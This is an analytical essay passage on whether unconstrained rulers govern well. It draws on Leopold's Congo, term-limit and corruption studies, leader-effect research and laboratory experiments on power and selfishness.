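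Leopold's removal in 1908 is another test. Conditions then improved considerably, but many of his officials kept their posts, and about two years later one was still massacring villagers who refused to collect rubber. Roes (2010), in *Towards a History of Mass Violence in the Etat Indépendant du Congo*, objects to the "excessive focus on King Leopold's character and motives" in accounts of the violence. Leopold set the terms on which his agents worked, but thousands of people carried out the killings, and their incentives and characters mattered too.

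### Whether the Congo showed the real Leopold

Bueno de Mesquita concludes that Leopold's murderous conduct as owner of the Congo reflects his real character better than his civic-minded conduct as king of Belgium. The usual reasoning about evidence partly supports him, since even a self-interested king would probably have backed reform after the riots of 1886, and Leopold's support for it therefore reveals little. In the Congo, he could have spared a great many lives by accepting lower profits, and few people could have forced him to.

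Leopold also chose the Congo's institutions, whereas in a proper experiment someone other than the subject assigns the constraints. He inherited the Belgian constitution but set up the Congo Free State himself. The lack of checks in the Congo was partly a result of his character, so it was not purely an outside cause of his conduct. This makes the case weaker evidence about institutions but stronger evidence about Leopold. He kept the system going long after he had reason to know about its abuses. The American George Washington Williams published an open letter to him about them in 1890, and Leopold later appointed a commission to protect the Congolese but made few serious reforms.

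Leopold did, however, depend to some extent on Congolese workers. He reportedly called cutting off hands idiotic because hands were the one thing he needed in the Congo. Olson's stationary bandit would have looked after such valuable workers. But Leopold's agents earned commissions on current rubber deliveries, and the vines near most villages soon ran out, so the agents had little reason to care whether the workers would be alive in ten years.

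Leopold's rule in the Congo is also uncertain evidence of what he would have done with absolute power in Belgium. He may have felt some benevolence towards Belgians and none towards Africans, in which case his conduct in both places would reflect his character. Bueno de Mesquita goes too far when he writes that Leopold did what the theory expects of "any unencumbered leader". His own examples of civic-minded autocrats contradict this, and one man's choices cannot show how common such rulers are.

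### Chiang Kai-shek and Jerry Rawlings

Other rulers have governed under two systems in succession, which gives other things more time to change. Bueno de Mesquita mentions Chiang Kai-shek, who led China's Nationalist government from 1928 until the Communists drove it to Taiwan in 1949, and then ruled Taiwan until his death in 1975. On the mainland, his government capped farm rents at 37.5% of the main crop in 1930 but rarely enforced the law. In Taiwan it enforced the cap, and in 1953 it made landlords give up much of their land, which it sold to their tenants.

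Chiang's supporters had changed by the time he carried out land reform in Taiwan. Landlords had been important to the Nationalists on the mainland, but Taiwan's landlords had little influence over a party that had just arrived. Chiang had also lost a civil war to a movement that promised land to peasants, and he now relied on American aid and had American advisers urging reform. He governed a much smaller territory, with good land records left by the Japanese. Voters did not force the reform on him, since he ruled Taiwan under martial law and never faced a competitive national election there. His character may not have changed, but he had learned how dangerous it could be to neglect the peasants.

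Jerry Rawlings, an air force officer, seized power in Ghana in 1979. His junta executed three former heads of state within weeks and handed over to an elected president a few months later. He overthrew that president at the end of 1981 and ruled without elections until 1992, when he won the presidency under a new constitution. He won again in 1996. In January 2001, at the end of the two terms the constitution allowed, he stepped down and handed power to the opposition candidate who had beaten his party's nominee.

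Rawlings was less violent as an elected president than he had been in 1979. But he was in his early thirties at the time of the executions and in his fifties when he left office, and in between, the Cold War had ended and foreign lenders had gained considerable influence over Ghana. The economic recovery for which many people credit him began with reforms he adopted in 1983, nine years before he faced voters, so elections cannot explain it. Like Leopold in the Congo, he helped choose his constraints. He accepted a constitution that limited his power, partly under pressure, and obeyed it when it required him to leave.

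### Governors who cannot run again

Term limits provide many more cases, because they remove the prospect of re-election and leave most other institutions in place. Comparing politicians who can run again with those who can't may not isolate the effect of that prospect, because a governor in his last permitted term has usually won re-election, and voters may have chosen him for his ability.

*Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, by James Alt, Ethan Bueno de Mesquita and Shanna Rose (2011), separates the effects of incentive and ability by studying 14 American states that raised their limit for governors from one term to two. A simplified version of the paper's model, in which half of all candidates are competent, illustrates the method. Incompetent governors always fail, competent ones who make an effort always succeed, and competent ones who make no effort succeed 60%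 of the time. Governors make an effort only if they can run again, and voters re-elect only those who succeed.

- A first-term governor who cannot run again succeeds 0.5 × 0.6 = 30% of the time.
- A first-term governor who can run again succeeds 50% of the time.
- A second-term governor who cannot run again succeeds 60% of the time, because voters have already removed the incompetent ones.

All first-term governors have won the same number of elections, so the gap between 30% and 50% is due to incentive. Both kinds of governor who cannot run again have no reason to make an effort, so the gap between 30% and 60% is due to ability. Someone who compared only governors in a two-term state would find that those with no election ahead did better, and might wrongly conclude that incentives did not matter.

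Alt and colleagues made these comparisons with data from 1950 to 2000. The baseline in the table is a first-term governor who cannot run again.

| Outcome | First-term governor who can run again | Second-term governor who cannot |
|---|---|---|
| State spending per person | About 5% lower | About 4% lower |
| State taxes per person | About 4% lower | About 3% lower |
| Interest rate on state borrowing | 0.06 points lower | 0.07 points lower |
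| Annual economic growth | 0.66 points higher | 0.45 points higher, not statistically significant |

Incentive and ability had effects of about the same size. This also helps to explain a finding by the economists Timothy Besley and Anne Case that term-limited governors taxed and spent more in earlier decades, but that the difference faded by the 1990s. As states moved to two-term limits, more of the governors barred from running had already won re-election.

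The figures for ability include the benefit of experience, which the method cannot separate from selection. They are weak evidence of kindness or honesty, since a governor can be competent without being kind or honest. Low taxes and spending are a debatable measure of good government, and economic growth is a less debatable one. Longer terms might have attracted better candidates, but Alt and colleagues found no significant rise in governors' previous political experience after the change.

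Strong incentives can make it harder for voters to select politicians for their character. *Replacement and Reputation* (2025), a theoretical paper, models elections in which some politicians are motivated from within and others are opportunists. If the prospect of re-election cannot induce full effort, opportunists eventually reveal themselves, and voters keep replacing them until they find a politician who works hard without being made to. If re-election can induce full effort, everyone may work hard, but voters may also get stuck replacing incumbents whose good records have let them relax. Weak incentives can therefore be better for finding good politicians, though voters have to put up with bad ones along the way.

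### Mayors and the money they steal

Brazil limits mayors to two consecutive terms, and in 2003 its federal government began choosing municipalities by lottery and auditing their use of federal money. In *Electoral Accountability and Corruption*, Ferraz and Finan (2011) used the audit reports on 476 municipalities to calculate the share of audited money that involved fraud, diversion or inflated bills. The average was 5.5% under first-term mayors and 7.4% under second-term mayors, who could not run again. They estimated that re-election incentives reduced the share by 27%.

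Second-term mayors had won re-election, so they might have been better at both politics and stealing. Ferraz and Finan therefore compared them with first-term mayors who went on to win re-election, and the gap remained. It also remained when they compared them with first-term mayors who had held office before, which makes it less likely that mayors simply learn to steal with experience. Among municipalities where the incumbent had narrowly won or lost, most estimates of the gap were about four percentage points, though some were too imprecise to rule out zero.

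The gap was about nine points in municipalities without local media, but small where there were local media or a public prosecutor. Mayors with no election ahead may still behave if they expect to be exposed or prosecuted.

A larger test gave weaker results. Dahis, Mattsson and Sales (2025), in *Reelection Incentives and Corruption*, used the language model GPT-4 to find evidence of corruption in 2,197 audit reports from 2003 to 2015. First-term mayors were 4.7 percentage points less likely to have any corruption in their reports, but they did not have significantly fewer cases or a significantly smaller share of corrupt spending. The close elections showed no clear effect. The model's estimates of the share of corrupt spending had a correlation of only about 0.45 with those of human readers, who did not agree closely with one another either, so poor measurement may explain some of the weakness.

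The effect also changed over time. Dahis and colleagues found it in the audits of 2003 and 2004, as Ferraz and Finan had, then almost nothing from 2005 to 2012, and a large effect again from 2013 to 2015. Prosecutions may partly explain this pattern. Mayors elected in 2004 and 2008 were more likely to face prosecution than those elected in 2000 or 2012, and prosecutors can charge a mayor in either term. If fear of prison keeps both first-term and second-term mayors honest, the difference between them disappears even though incentives still matter. Dahis and colleagues looked for this explanation after seeing the pattern, so it is less convincing than a successful prediction would have been.

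In Brazil, researchers can also easily mistake a mayor's position for a personal trait. Earlier research suggested that female mayors were less corrupt, but Peveri and Tricaud (2026), in *Do Female Leaders Reduce Corruption?*, used close elections between men and women over two decades and found no effect of gender. They found a difference only in a small group of early audits, in which the men and women also differed sharply in whether they were incumbents. Peveri and Tricaud think incumbency probably explains the earlier result.

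The prospect of re-election doesn't always improve conduct. *Re-election, Fiscal Rules and Federalism* (Ferreira and Bugarin, 2024) found that Brazilian first-term mayors who had faced competitive elections concentrated their spending in election years. *Effectiveness of Term Limits Combating Administrative Corruption* (Rodriguez, 2025) compared Portuguese municipalities where the mayor could run again in 2013 with similar ones where term limits prevented it, and associates the limits with a large fall in corruption among career civil servants. This can be consistent with the Brazilian results, since a mayor who expects to leave may steal more himself while his officials lose a protector.

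All these comparisons are between different mayors or governors, so they only approximate holding the person fixed. American state legislators allow a closer test because many serve three or four terms before reaching a term limit, and their last term can be compared with their own earlier ones. In 14 states, legislators worked less hard in their final permitted term, when they no longer faced re-election. They missed about 12.7% of votes, compared with the roughly 10% otherwise expected. They also sponsored one or two fewer bills, against an average of 27, and did about 8% less committee work, though party leaders may have been responsible for some of the drop in committee work. Their voting did not become more extreme or more moderate.

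## Measuring how much the individual ruler matters, and how often for the better

Researchers can also do the reverse and look at countries that changed rulers while their institutions stayed roughly the same. If a country's results then shift more than usual, the ruler probably made a difference. The part of a country's results that is due to who the ruler is, and not to circumstances or institutions, is called a leader effect. In theory, leader effects should be largest where rulers have few supporters to satisfy and therefore have a large discretionary surplus.

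Most changes of ruler are no use for measuring how much the ruler matters. Voters tend to throw out governments in recessions, and coups are less common when the economy is growing, so a recovery under a new ruler may only be the end of the slump during which he took power. A fair comparison needs rulers who left office for reasons unrelated to how the country was doing.

### Rulers who died in office

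In *Do Leaders Matter?* (2005), Jones and Olken studied how economic growth changed after national leaders died in office from causes such as heart attacks, cancer and plane crashes. Of 1,108 leaders who held power between 1945 and 2000, 105 died in office. Jones and Olken excluded 28 assassinations because a failing economy might provoke one. For 57 of the remaining 77 deaths, all from illness or accident, they could compare growth in the five years before and after.

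Growth jumps around in most countries anyway, so they first worked out how large the changes would be if leaders made no difference. Suppose annual growth has a standard deviation, the usual measure of spread, of σ. Two five-year averages will then differ by chance with a variance of 2σ²/5. Now suppose that one standard deviation of leader quality is worth θ points of growth a year. Replacing one leader with another, unrelated one adds 2θ² to the variance. The actual variance divided by the variance expected from chance is therefore

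1 + 5θ²/σ²

Across the 57 deaths, this ratio was 1.31. Growth in these countries had a standard deviation of about 6 points, so θ is about 1.5 points a year. An extra 1.5 points of growth a year for twenty years would make a country about 35% richer.

For autocrats alone, the ratio was 1.62, which makes θ about 2.1 points. Jones and Olken found no detectable effect for democratic leaders. Among autocrats, the effect was strong where there were no political parties and absent where there were some. It was also stronger where there was no legislature. These groups are small, so the differences among autocrats are only suggestive. The main result passed two checks. Growth did not predict when leaders would die, and the same comparison around false dates, set five or six years before the actual deaths, showed nothing unusual.

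Mao's death in 1976 is one of the 57. China grew by 1.7% a year under him, in the years for which there are data, and by 5.9% a year afterwards. In Mozambique, Samora Machel nationalised all private land and fought an insurgency, and the economy shrank by 7.7% a year until he died in a plane crash. After his death it grew by 2.4% a year.

Mozambique also shows that other things can change when a ruler dies. Machel's successor moved the country towards free markets, peace and multiparty elections, so the institutions changed along with the ruler. A new ruler may also rely on different supporters, as Deng did. A leader effect therefore includes whatever arrives with the new ruler, such as his competence, economic ideas and allies, as well as his character.

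The method measures how much leaders differ but cannot show whether they are usually good or bad. Growth rose after some deaths and fell after others, and the average change was almost exactly zero. The length of a leader's rule did not predict the change in growth. It might have if power steadily made rulers worse at their job.

### Kings who inherited the throne

Jones and Olken had no direct measure of what the leaders were like. *History's Masters* (Ottinger and Voigtländer, 2025) measures rulers' personal qualities in a setting where those qualities were assigned almost at random. It covers 339 reigns in 13 European states between the tenth and eighteenth centuries. Most of these rulers inherited their thrones, so they had not fought for power or been picked for their talent.

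Frederick Adams Woods, an American biologist, made the ratings. For books published in 1906 and 1913, he read historians' accounts of monarchs and graded each monarch as capable, incapable or somewhere in between. He also graded how well the state did during each reign. However, historians may have called a king able because his country prospered.

Ottinger and Voigtländer avoided this problem by using how inbred each king was. Royal families had married their relatives for centuries, which damaged the intelligence of some of their children, and nobody understood the harm until the twentieth century. His ancestors' marriages determined how inbred a king was, so the success of his reign could not have affected it.

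Geneticists measure inbreeding by the chance that a person's two copies of a gene both come from the same ancestor, which is 6.25% for the children of first cousins and 25% for the children of siblings. For Carlos II of Spain, who became king in 1665, it was 25.4%, because his parents were uncle and niece and their ancestors had also intermarried. He did not talk until he was four or walk until he was eight, and Spain declined under him. For Carlos III, who inherited the same throne in 1759, it was 3.9%. Woods thought him efficient and just, and Spain did well during his reign.

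An extra standard deviation of inbreeding lowered a ruler's ability by 0.29 standard deviations and reduced his state's territory by 4.7% over the reign. If inbreeding harmed the state only by making the ruler less able, an extra standard deviation of ability increased territory by 4.7 ÷ 0.29, or about 16%. The same method gives a 14% increase in the number of people living in the state's towns.

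That calculation fails if inbreeding was connected with a state's fortunes in some other way. A family in trouble might have married its cousins for safety and left the next king a weak country. But Ottinger and Voigtländer found much the same results when they used only the inbreeding from before the parents' generation, which does not depend on the parents' choice to marry a close relative. Inbreeding also made rulers less emotionally stable, though this seems to account for much less of the damage than lower intelligence does.

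Where a parliament or some other body placed substantial limits on the monarch, his ability had no detectable effect on territory. A standard deviation more ability meant about 14% more territory for unconstrained rulers, while the estimate for constrained rulers was slightly below zero and statistically indistinguishable from it. England fits this pattern, since its rulers' abilities mattered about as much as those of French and Spanish kings before 1600, but not afterwards, when Parliament was growing stronger.

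This is the closest match in the historical record to the prediction of the discretionary surplus theory, but it rests on few cases. Ottinger and Voigtländer's *Supplement to History's Masters* classes only about 5% of the reigns, fewer than twenty, as constrained. A cruder measure, based on how often parliaments met, gave a similar result.

The study measures rulers' ability and gives little evidence about their goodness. Woods wrote that he left moral traits out of his grades for intellect "as far as possible". Taking a neighbour's towns counts as success, and able kings increased their urban population mainly by gaining territory. They did fight fewer foreign wars than other kings, but they won more of their battles, so they may simply have been better at choosing whom to attack.

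Woods graded the morals of royalty separately, and in the 1930s the psychologist Edward Thorndike had assistants regrade the morality and intellect of more than 300 nobles. Ottinger and Voigtländer did not use these moral grades. They did measure "non-cognitive ability", but rulers scored higher for being outgoing and emotionally stable, and a cruel king could be both. Someone could use the old grades to test whether kinder kings governed better when nobody could stop them, but the grades would need care. Woods was a eugenicist, and according to *An “American Galton”* (2025), an article on his life and work, he set out to prove that heredity shaped both intelligence and morality. His prejudice might distort a study of virtue. It does little damage to the study of ability, because he expected intermarriage among royal families to produce better rulers and the results showed the opposite.

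### Telling a good ruler from a lucky one

Even if rulers matter in general, it may be impossible to say which ones did well. Suppose a ruler holds office for six years and luck moves annual growth with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. Luck will then move his six-year average with a standard deviation of about 2 points, more than the 1.5 points that Jones and Olken attribute to leaders. In 2021 the political scientists Christopher Berry and Anthony Fowler proposed a test that accounts for luck by repeatedly shuffling leaders' terms at random within each country and checking whether the real terms explain the country's results better than the shuffled ones. Such a test can detect that leaders matter without identifying the good ones.

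In *Leader Value Added*, Easterly and Pennings (2020) tried to identify which leaders affected economic growth, using a method that education researchers use to judge teachers by their pupils' test scores. They compared growth under each leader with growth in the rest of the region that year and under the country's other leaders, then shrank the noisier estimates further towards zero. Of roughly 650 leaders since 1950 with at least three years in office, only about 45 had an effect distinguishable from zero. Seretse Khama, the first president of Botswana, had the largest positive effect. Raoul Cédras, a Haitian general whose coup brought crippling foreign sanctions, had the most clearly negative effect.

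Average growth during a leader's time in office, the measure most people use, is a very poor estimate of the leader's contribution to growth. In Easterly and Pennings's simulations, it was off by 3.2 percentage points a year, while assuming that every leader contributed nothing gave an error of only 1.5 points. When average growth was a point higher, the leader's true contribution was only 0.18 points higher. On that basis, a ruler whose country grew 5 points a year faster than its region probably contributed about 0.9 points of the difference.

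Easterly and Pennings accept that leaders matter and that autocrats vary more than democratic leaders, and their estimate of how much leaders vary is close to Jones and Olken's. But growth in autocracies is so erratic that individual autocrats were no more likely to stand out than individual democratic leaders.

Easterly (2011), in *Benevolent Autocrats*, is more sceptical. He found that growth varied far more within a single ruler's term than between one ruler's term and the next. The opposite should hold if good and bad autocrats were the reason autocracies have more booms and more collapses than democracies, as many economists have argued. Easterly thinks it more likely that democracies are better at absorbing outside shocks, such as a fall in commodity prices. He adds that autocracies are also poorer, more often at war and more dependent on commodities, any of which could make growth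 erratic whoever was in charge.

Easterly also thinks that people reason badly about the success stories. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 60 of 100 countries are autocracies and six of them boom, while only one of the 40 democracies does. Six of the seven booming countries are autocracies, but nine in ten autocracies do not boom. Anyone who studied only the booms would greatly overestimate how often countries boom under autocrats.

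### Counting the good autocrats

*How often do dictators have positive economic effects?* (Rizio and Skali, 2020) also examines the failures. It covers 1,268 leaders in 133 countries between 1858 and 2010, and classes 617 of them as autocrats by their average score on Polity, the dataset that also supplied the indices for selectorate theory. The main test has 661 autocrats because it includes leaders who ruled autocratically for only part of their time. The definition is loose, since anyone who scored below 6 on a scale from −10 to 10 counts, including some rulers who had to face elections.

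Rizio and Skali tested whether growth under each of 661 autocrats was so high, or so low, that chance would produce such growth only 2.5% of the time. If autocrats had no effect on growth, about 17 should pass each test by chance. They found 22 "growth-positive" autocrats (3.3%), close enough to 17 to be chance, but 45 "growth-negative" ones (6.8%), far too many to be chance. They ran 68 versions of the count, with different definitions of autocracy and different measures of success, including employment, avoiding recessions, and spending on health and education. The share of successful autocrats never exceeded the chance rate by a statistically significant margin.

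They describe their figure for growth-positive autocrats as an upper bound on how common benevolence is. A growth-positive autocrat may care about his people, or he may be a stationary bandit who wants more to tax. Growth data cannot separate the two, so the figure includes both, and the share who are benevolent can be no higher.

This is right, but it covers only benevolent rulers whose countries did conspicuously well. It leaves out kind rulers who had bad luck or bad ideas, and most rulers who did moderately well. If luck moves growth by 6 points a year and an autocrat lasts nine years, about the average in the data, luck will move his average by 2 points. To count as growth-positive, he must beat the baseline by about 4 points a year. A ruler who really added 2 points a year would manage that about one time in six. The 3.3% therefore doesn't measure the share of autocrats who are good,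 or even the share who are good for growth.

The choice of baseline also affects the count. Rizio and Skali compare autocrats with democracies, and growth averaged about 0.8 points a year lower under autocrats. If every autocrat held growth back by exactly 0.8 points and they differed only in luck, more of them would fall in the bottom group than in the top one. The middle column of the table shows this case, using the same rough figures of 6 points and nine years.

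| Result | Expected if autocrats have no effect | Expected if every autocrat costs 0.8 points | Found by Rizio and Skali |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth-positive | 2.5% | 0.9% | 3.3% |
| Growth-negative | 2.5% | 5.9% | 6.8% |

Slightly slower growth under every autocrat would therefore produce nearly as many failures as Rizio and Skali found, and fewer successes. Their count is decent evidence that autocracies grow more slowly than democracies, but much weaker evidence that unusually harmful autocrats outnumber unusually helpful ones.

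They also compared growth before and after these rulers took power. Growth fell by 6.5 to 9.6 points a year when growth-negative autocrats took over. Some fall was inevitable, because a group selected for poor growth in office will include many rulers whose bad luck began after they took power. For growth-positive autocrats, they found no statistically significant change and concluded that these rulers were "riding the wave" of earlier success. That conclusion is too strong, because all their estimates were increases, of 2.8 to 6.1 points a year, and with only about 23 rulers they were too imprecise to rule out zero.

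Autocrats may also look better than they are because their governments exaggerate economic growth. The economist Luis Martínez, whose work Easterly and Pennings cite, compared official growth figures with satellite measurements of countries' lights at night and found that autocracies systematically overstate their growth. Some of the 22 successes may therefore have been counted only because of false statistics, and some failures may have been missed.

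### Autocrats who could lose their jobs

Some autocracies grow quickly for decades. "Making Autocracy Work" (2008), by the economists Timothy Besley and Masayuki Kudamatsu, offers an explanation that has little to do with the ruler's character. In their model, as Rizio and Skali describe it, the autocrat comes from one of two rival groups, and the leading members of his own group can remove him. Removing him is risky because the other group may win the contest that follows. If the leading members expect to stay in power without him, they will remove a bad ruler, so he governs well to keep his job. If they expect to lose power with him, they tolerate almost anything. A ruler therefore gains by making it impossible for them to remove him.

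Besley and Kudamatsu found that leaders changed more often in successful autocracies than in unsuccessful ones, as their model predicts. Easterly takes their argument to mean that autocracy works best when the individual leader matters least. That would also explain why Jones and Olken found no leader effect among autocrats with political parties, since the leader's identity matters less when the party can replace him. If Besley and Kudamatsu are right, many of the best-governed autocracies are poor evidence that their rulers were benevolent, because those rulers were accountable to others.

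### Lee Kuan Yew and Paul Kagame

Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister of Singapore from 1959 to 1990, is the most famous candidate for a benevolent autocrat. Average income rose from about $500 a year at independence in 1965 to about $12,000 when he stepped down. His government built homes for most of the population and kept its officials unusually honest. It also held opponents without trial, one of them for more than twenty years, and his party won every seat in parliament at four general elections in a row.

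It is hard to say how much of Singapore's success was due to Lee. Hong Kong also grew very fast in those decades, under a series of little-known British governors, and Singapore kept growing after Lee left office. Trade, location and institutions must deserve some of the credit, although Lee did a lot to build the institutions. He also governed for so long that there is little to compare him with, and Easterly and Pennings give this as one reason they could not identify many leaders' contributions.

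Lee's motives are harder still to judge, because for much of his career a generous ruler and a selfish but far-sighted one would have done many of the same things. With no opposition in parliament, he could have tried to loot the country, as Mobutu did, and it counts in his favour that he didn't. But Mobutu had copper to exploit, while Singapore lived on its port and on foreign companies that could have moved elsewhere, so looting would soon have left little to take. Lee had also learned early that he could lose his supporters, when a split in his party in 1961 left his government with a bare majority.

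Paul Kagame of Rwanda is a more contested case. He has been the country's most powerful man since his rebel army ended the genocide of the Tutsi in 1994, and its president since 2000. The economy grew by about 7% a year over the next two decades, and the death rate among young children fell by roughly three-quarters. Part of the growth was recovery from the genocide, and researchers have disputed official figures that showed poverty falling in the early 2010s.

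Kagame's government has jailed opposition politicians, and he won the 2024 election with about 99% of the vote. A 2010 United Nations report described massacres of Hutu refugees in Congo by Rwandan troops and their allies in 1996 and 1997, and UN experts have since reported Rwandan support for rebels there. The government rejects these findings. If they are accurate, judging Kagame only by Rwanda's growth would leave out some of the most important things he has done.

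Kagame also depended on foreign donors, who for years paid for a large part of Rwanda's budget and wanted to see growth and healthier children. His achievements in those areas are therefore weak evidence about his character. His conduct in Congo might be better evidence, since several donors suspended aid over it in 2012. But a ruler who cared about Rwandans might also have intervened there, because some of the men who carried out the genocide had fled to Congo and attacked Rwanda from there.

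### What growth leaves out

Growth is a poor measure of a ruler's goodness, even leaving stationary bandits aside. If Bueno de Mesquita is right that Mao sincerely wanted to help the poor, Mao was a well-meaning failure. A ruler could also stop torturing prisoners, or share the country's income more fairly, without changing the growth rate. Spending on health and education is a slightly better measure, but a ruler may pay for clinics because healthy workers produce more.

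The other limit is that every autocrat in these studies still depended on other people's support. Even the least constrained had to keep soldiers loyal, and most also needed taxpayers or donors. Leader effects were larger where there were no parties, legislatures or strong parliaments, so it is reasonable to expect the individual ruler to matter even more when there is nobody left to satisfy, though this doesn't tell us whether the results would be better or worse.

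## Separating bad people who seek power from people whom power changes

A cruel ruler may have been cruel before he had power. Or he may have been an ordinary man whom power made worse, or a frightened one who thought mercy would get him killed. Leader effects can't separate these cases because they measure what happened to a country, not what its ruler was like beforehand.

The remedy for bad rule depends on why rulers behave badly. If most bad rulers are bad people who wanted the job, a well-chosen person might be safe to trust with power. If power changes people, somebody must also be able to remove a ruler who began well. If rulers are cruel because they are afraid, a secure ruler might be milder, although the same security would protect a cruel one. Scientific American's *When Power Turns Toxic* contrasts Lord Acton's remark that power tends to corrupt with the theory that ruthless people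 rise because they are ruthless, but both could be true of the same ruler.

### Whether ruthless people rise

In a violent state, someone who wants to rule may have to betray a patron, threaten rivals and order troops to fire on a crowd. People who won't do these things drop out. Even a modest advantage for the ruthless compounds over successive rounds of competition. Suppose 10% of contenders are ruthless and they are twice as likely as the others to survive each of three rounds. The odds that a contender is ruthless start at 1 to 9 and double three times, to 8 to 9, so about 47% of the people who reach the top are ruthless.

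Ruthlessness may give no advantage where a contender needs willing allies. Myerson's captains, for example, would not fight for a leader they expected to cheat them. In 2020 the psychologist Cameron Anderson and colleagues published two studies that measured students' personalities and then, about 14 years later, how much power they had at work. Selfish, combative and manipulative people had no more power than anyone else. They intimidated colleagues more, which helped them, but they were also less generous, which held them back. The studies covered ordinary careers, so the result may not apply to a civil war.

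Research on dark personality traits also gives only modest support to the selection theory. Karen Landay, Peter Harms and Marcus Credé reviewed studies of psychopathy and leadership in 2019 and found that people with psychopathic tendencies were very slightly more likely to become leaders and very slightly worse at leading. The pattern looks stronger among heads of government. Alessandro Nai and Emre Toros (2020) collected experts' ratings of politicians around the world and found that autocrats scored higher than other leaders on narcissism, psychopathy and Machiavellianism. But the experts already knew how these leaders had governed, and a rating made after years in office cannot show what someone was like before taking power.

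The best data on who enters politics come from Sweden. *Who Becomes a Politician?* (Dal Bó, Finan and colleagues, 2017) used records on the country's whole population, including the tests of intelligence and leadership that young men took for military service. On average, politicians scored higher on both than the people they represented. They also outscored their own brothers, so a privileged upbringing does not explain the difference, and they came from rich and poor families in nearly even proportions. A democracy can therefore attract able people, but the tests did not measure whether those people were also honest or kind.

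Two sets of experiments measured honesty. Rema Hanna and Shing-Yi Wang asked Indian students to roll dice in private and paid them more for reporting higher numbers. Students whose totals were suspiciously high were more likely to want government jobs. When Sebastian Barfort and colleagues ran a similar experiment in Denmark, the honest students were more likely to want to work for the state. A dishonest official can make far more money in India than in Denmark, which may explain the difference. If so, the kind of person who seeks an office depends on what he could get away with in it, and unchecked power should attract worse people than a seat on a Swedish council does.

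### Giving people power at random

An experimenter can rule out selection by deciding who gets power. In 1972 the psychologist David Kipnis had 28 business students each supervise workers on a simulated task. Half could raise or cut the workers' pay and transfer them to other jobs, while the other half could only persuade. MacLellan (2013), in *Replication of Kipnis’ “Does Power Corrupt?”*, reports that the supervisors with power relied on persuasion in 16% of their attempts to influence workers, while the others used it every time. That contrast means little because the others had no other way to influence workers.

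Kipnis also found that supervisors with power thought less of their workers' abilities, and that only 35% of them wanted to meet a worker for coffee, compared with 79% of those without it. But each group had only 14 people, so the difference was between five people and eleven, and chance alone would produce a gap that large in about one experiment in twenty. MacLellan found no earlier attempt to repeat the study, so he ran a small pilot as an undergraduate, in which supervisors hardly ever used their powers. The pilot was much too small to overturn Kipnis's result, but the original study was not strong evidence either.

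The Stanford prison experiment of 1971 is better known but less reliable. Philip Zimbardo assigned students at random to play guards or prisoners, and stopped after six days because the guards were mistreating the prisoners. In 2019 the French researcher Thibault Le Texier used the experiment's archives to show that the organisers had coached the guards, so some of the cruelty may have been obedience to the organisers.

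Bendahan, Zehnder and colleagues, in *Leader corruption depends on power and testosterone* (2015), used real money and gave no such coaching. They picked 162 Swiss business students at random to be leaders. Each leader had one or three anonymous followers in the same room. The leader alone chose how to divide points that everyone could exchange for cash. A leader could keep the default division, give up a little to help the followers, or take 50 extra points, which reduced the followers' total by 60. Some leaders could also take 150 extra points, which reduced the followers' total by 180.

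| Leader's position | Most the leader could gain | What each follower then lost | Estimated chance of a selfish choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| One follower, three options | 50 | 60 | 39% |
| Three followers, three options | 50 | 20 | 61% |
| One follower, four options | 150 | 180 | 59% |
| Three followers, four options | 150 | 60 | 78% |

Leaders were chosen at random, so selection cannot explain the rise from 39% to 78%. But the leaders' values need not have changed either. The fourth option offered three times as much money. Having more followers did not earn a leader more money, but it spread the loss, so each person lost 20 points instead of 60. Someone who dislikes hurting any one person badly would behave more selfishly with three followers than with one, even if his values stayed the same. Bendahan and colleagues call the result corruption, but the bad-incentives explanation predicts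 it too.

Their second experiment followed 168 leaders through 15 rounds. Before anybody knew who would lead, all the participants said what a responsible leader should do, and only about 3% chose the selfish option. The experimenters then gave 72 of the leaders more power in two steps, adding two followers after the fifth round and the most selfish option after the tenth. Among leaders who had not endorsed selfishness, 47% of those with little power never acted selfishly in the last ten rounds, compared with 19% of those with more power.

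Most of the change came when leaders could take a bigger prize. The estimated chance that a leader would choose selfishly in all five rounds of a stage rose from 20% to 25% when leaders gained extra followers, an increase that could be due to chance, and then to 39% when the most selfish option became available. It stayed at about 14% for leaders whose power remained low. Leaders who scored well on a test of honesty behaved better at first, but honesty had no detectable protective effect once they gained power. Power had more than twice as large an effect on leaders with high testosterone as on those with low testosterone.

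The leaders kept their extra power until the end. If they had lost it and gone back to their earlier choices, temptation would have been the likely cause of their selfishness. Continued selfishness would have suggested that the leaders themselves had changed.

Other experiments come closer to measuring such a change. Giurge, van Dijke and colleagues (2019), in *Does power corrupt the mind?*, found that having more followers lowered leaders' scores on principled moral reasoning. Mead (2018) found that gaining power made people with high testosterone more narcissistic, mainly by making them feel more entitled. These were brief laboratory studies, so they can't show whether holding power for ten years would change a person permanently.

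### Whether power changes people or frees them

Power may instead let people act on impulses they already had. In 2003 the psychologists Dacher Keltner, Deborah Gruenfeld and Cameron Anderson proposed the approach-inhibition theory. They argued that powerful people pay more attention to rewards and act more freely, while people without power watch for threats and hold back. If so, power would make a greedy person act more greedily and a generous person more generously, revealing their character more than corrupting it.

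*The approach-inhibition theory of power* (2025) tested these predictions across 813 samples with 269,534 participants and found good support for them. Tyler Sabey, who led this work, compares power to caffeine in W. P. Carey School of Business' *Why power makes people bolder* (2026), saying that it "enhances or ignites what would normally be there". The analysis linked power to both more helping and more aggression. That fits his comparison but does not prove it, because the people who helped in some studies may have been quite similar to the people who were aggressive in others.

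Katherine DeCelles and colleagues tested the idea more directly in *Does power corrupt or enable?* (2012). They first measured participants' moral identity, or how important being a moral person was to their view of themselves. Participants then wrote about either a time when they had power or an ordinary day, and took up to ten points each from a shared pool. Taking more improved their chance of winning a prize but risked emptying the pool for everyone. People who had written about an ordinary day took about 6.5 points. Among those who had written about power, people with a weak moral identity took about 7.5 and people with a strong one about 5.5. A survey of working adults showed the same pattern.

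If this is right, a well-chosen person would become safer with power. The honest leaders in Bendahan and colleagues' experiment are evidence against that. The experiment deserves more weight than DeCelles's study because its leaders had real power over other people's money, while DeCelles's participants only remembered having power.

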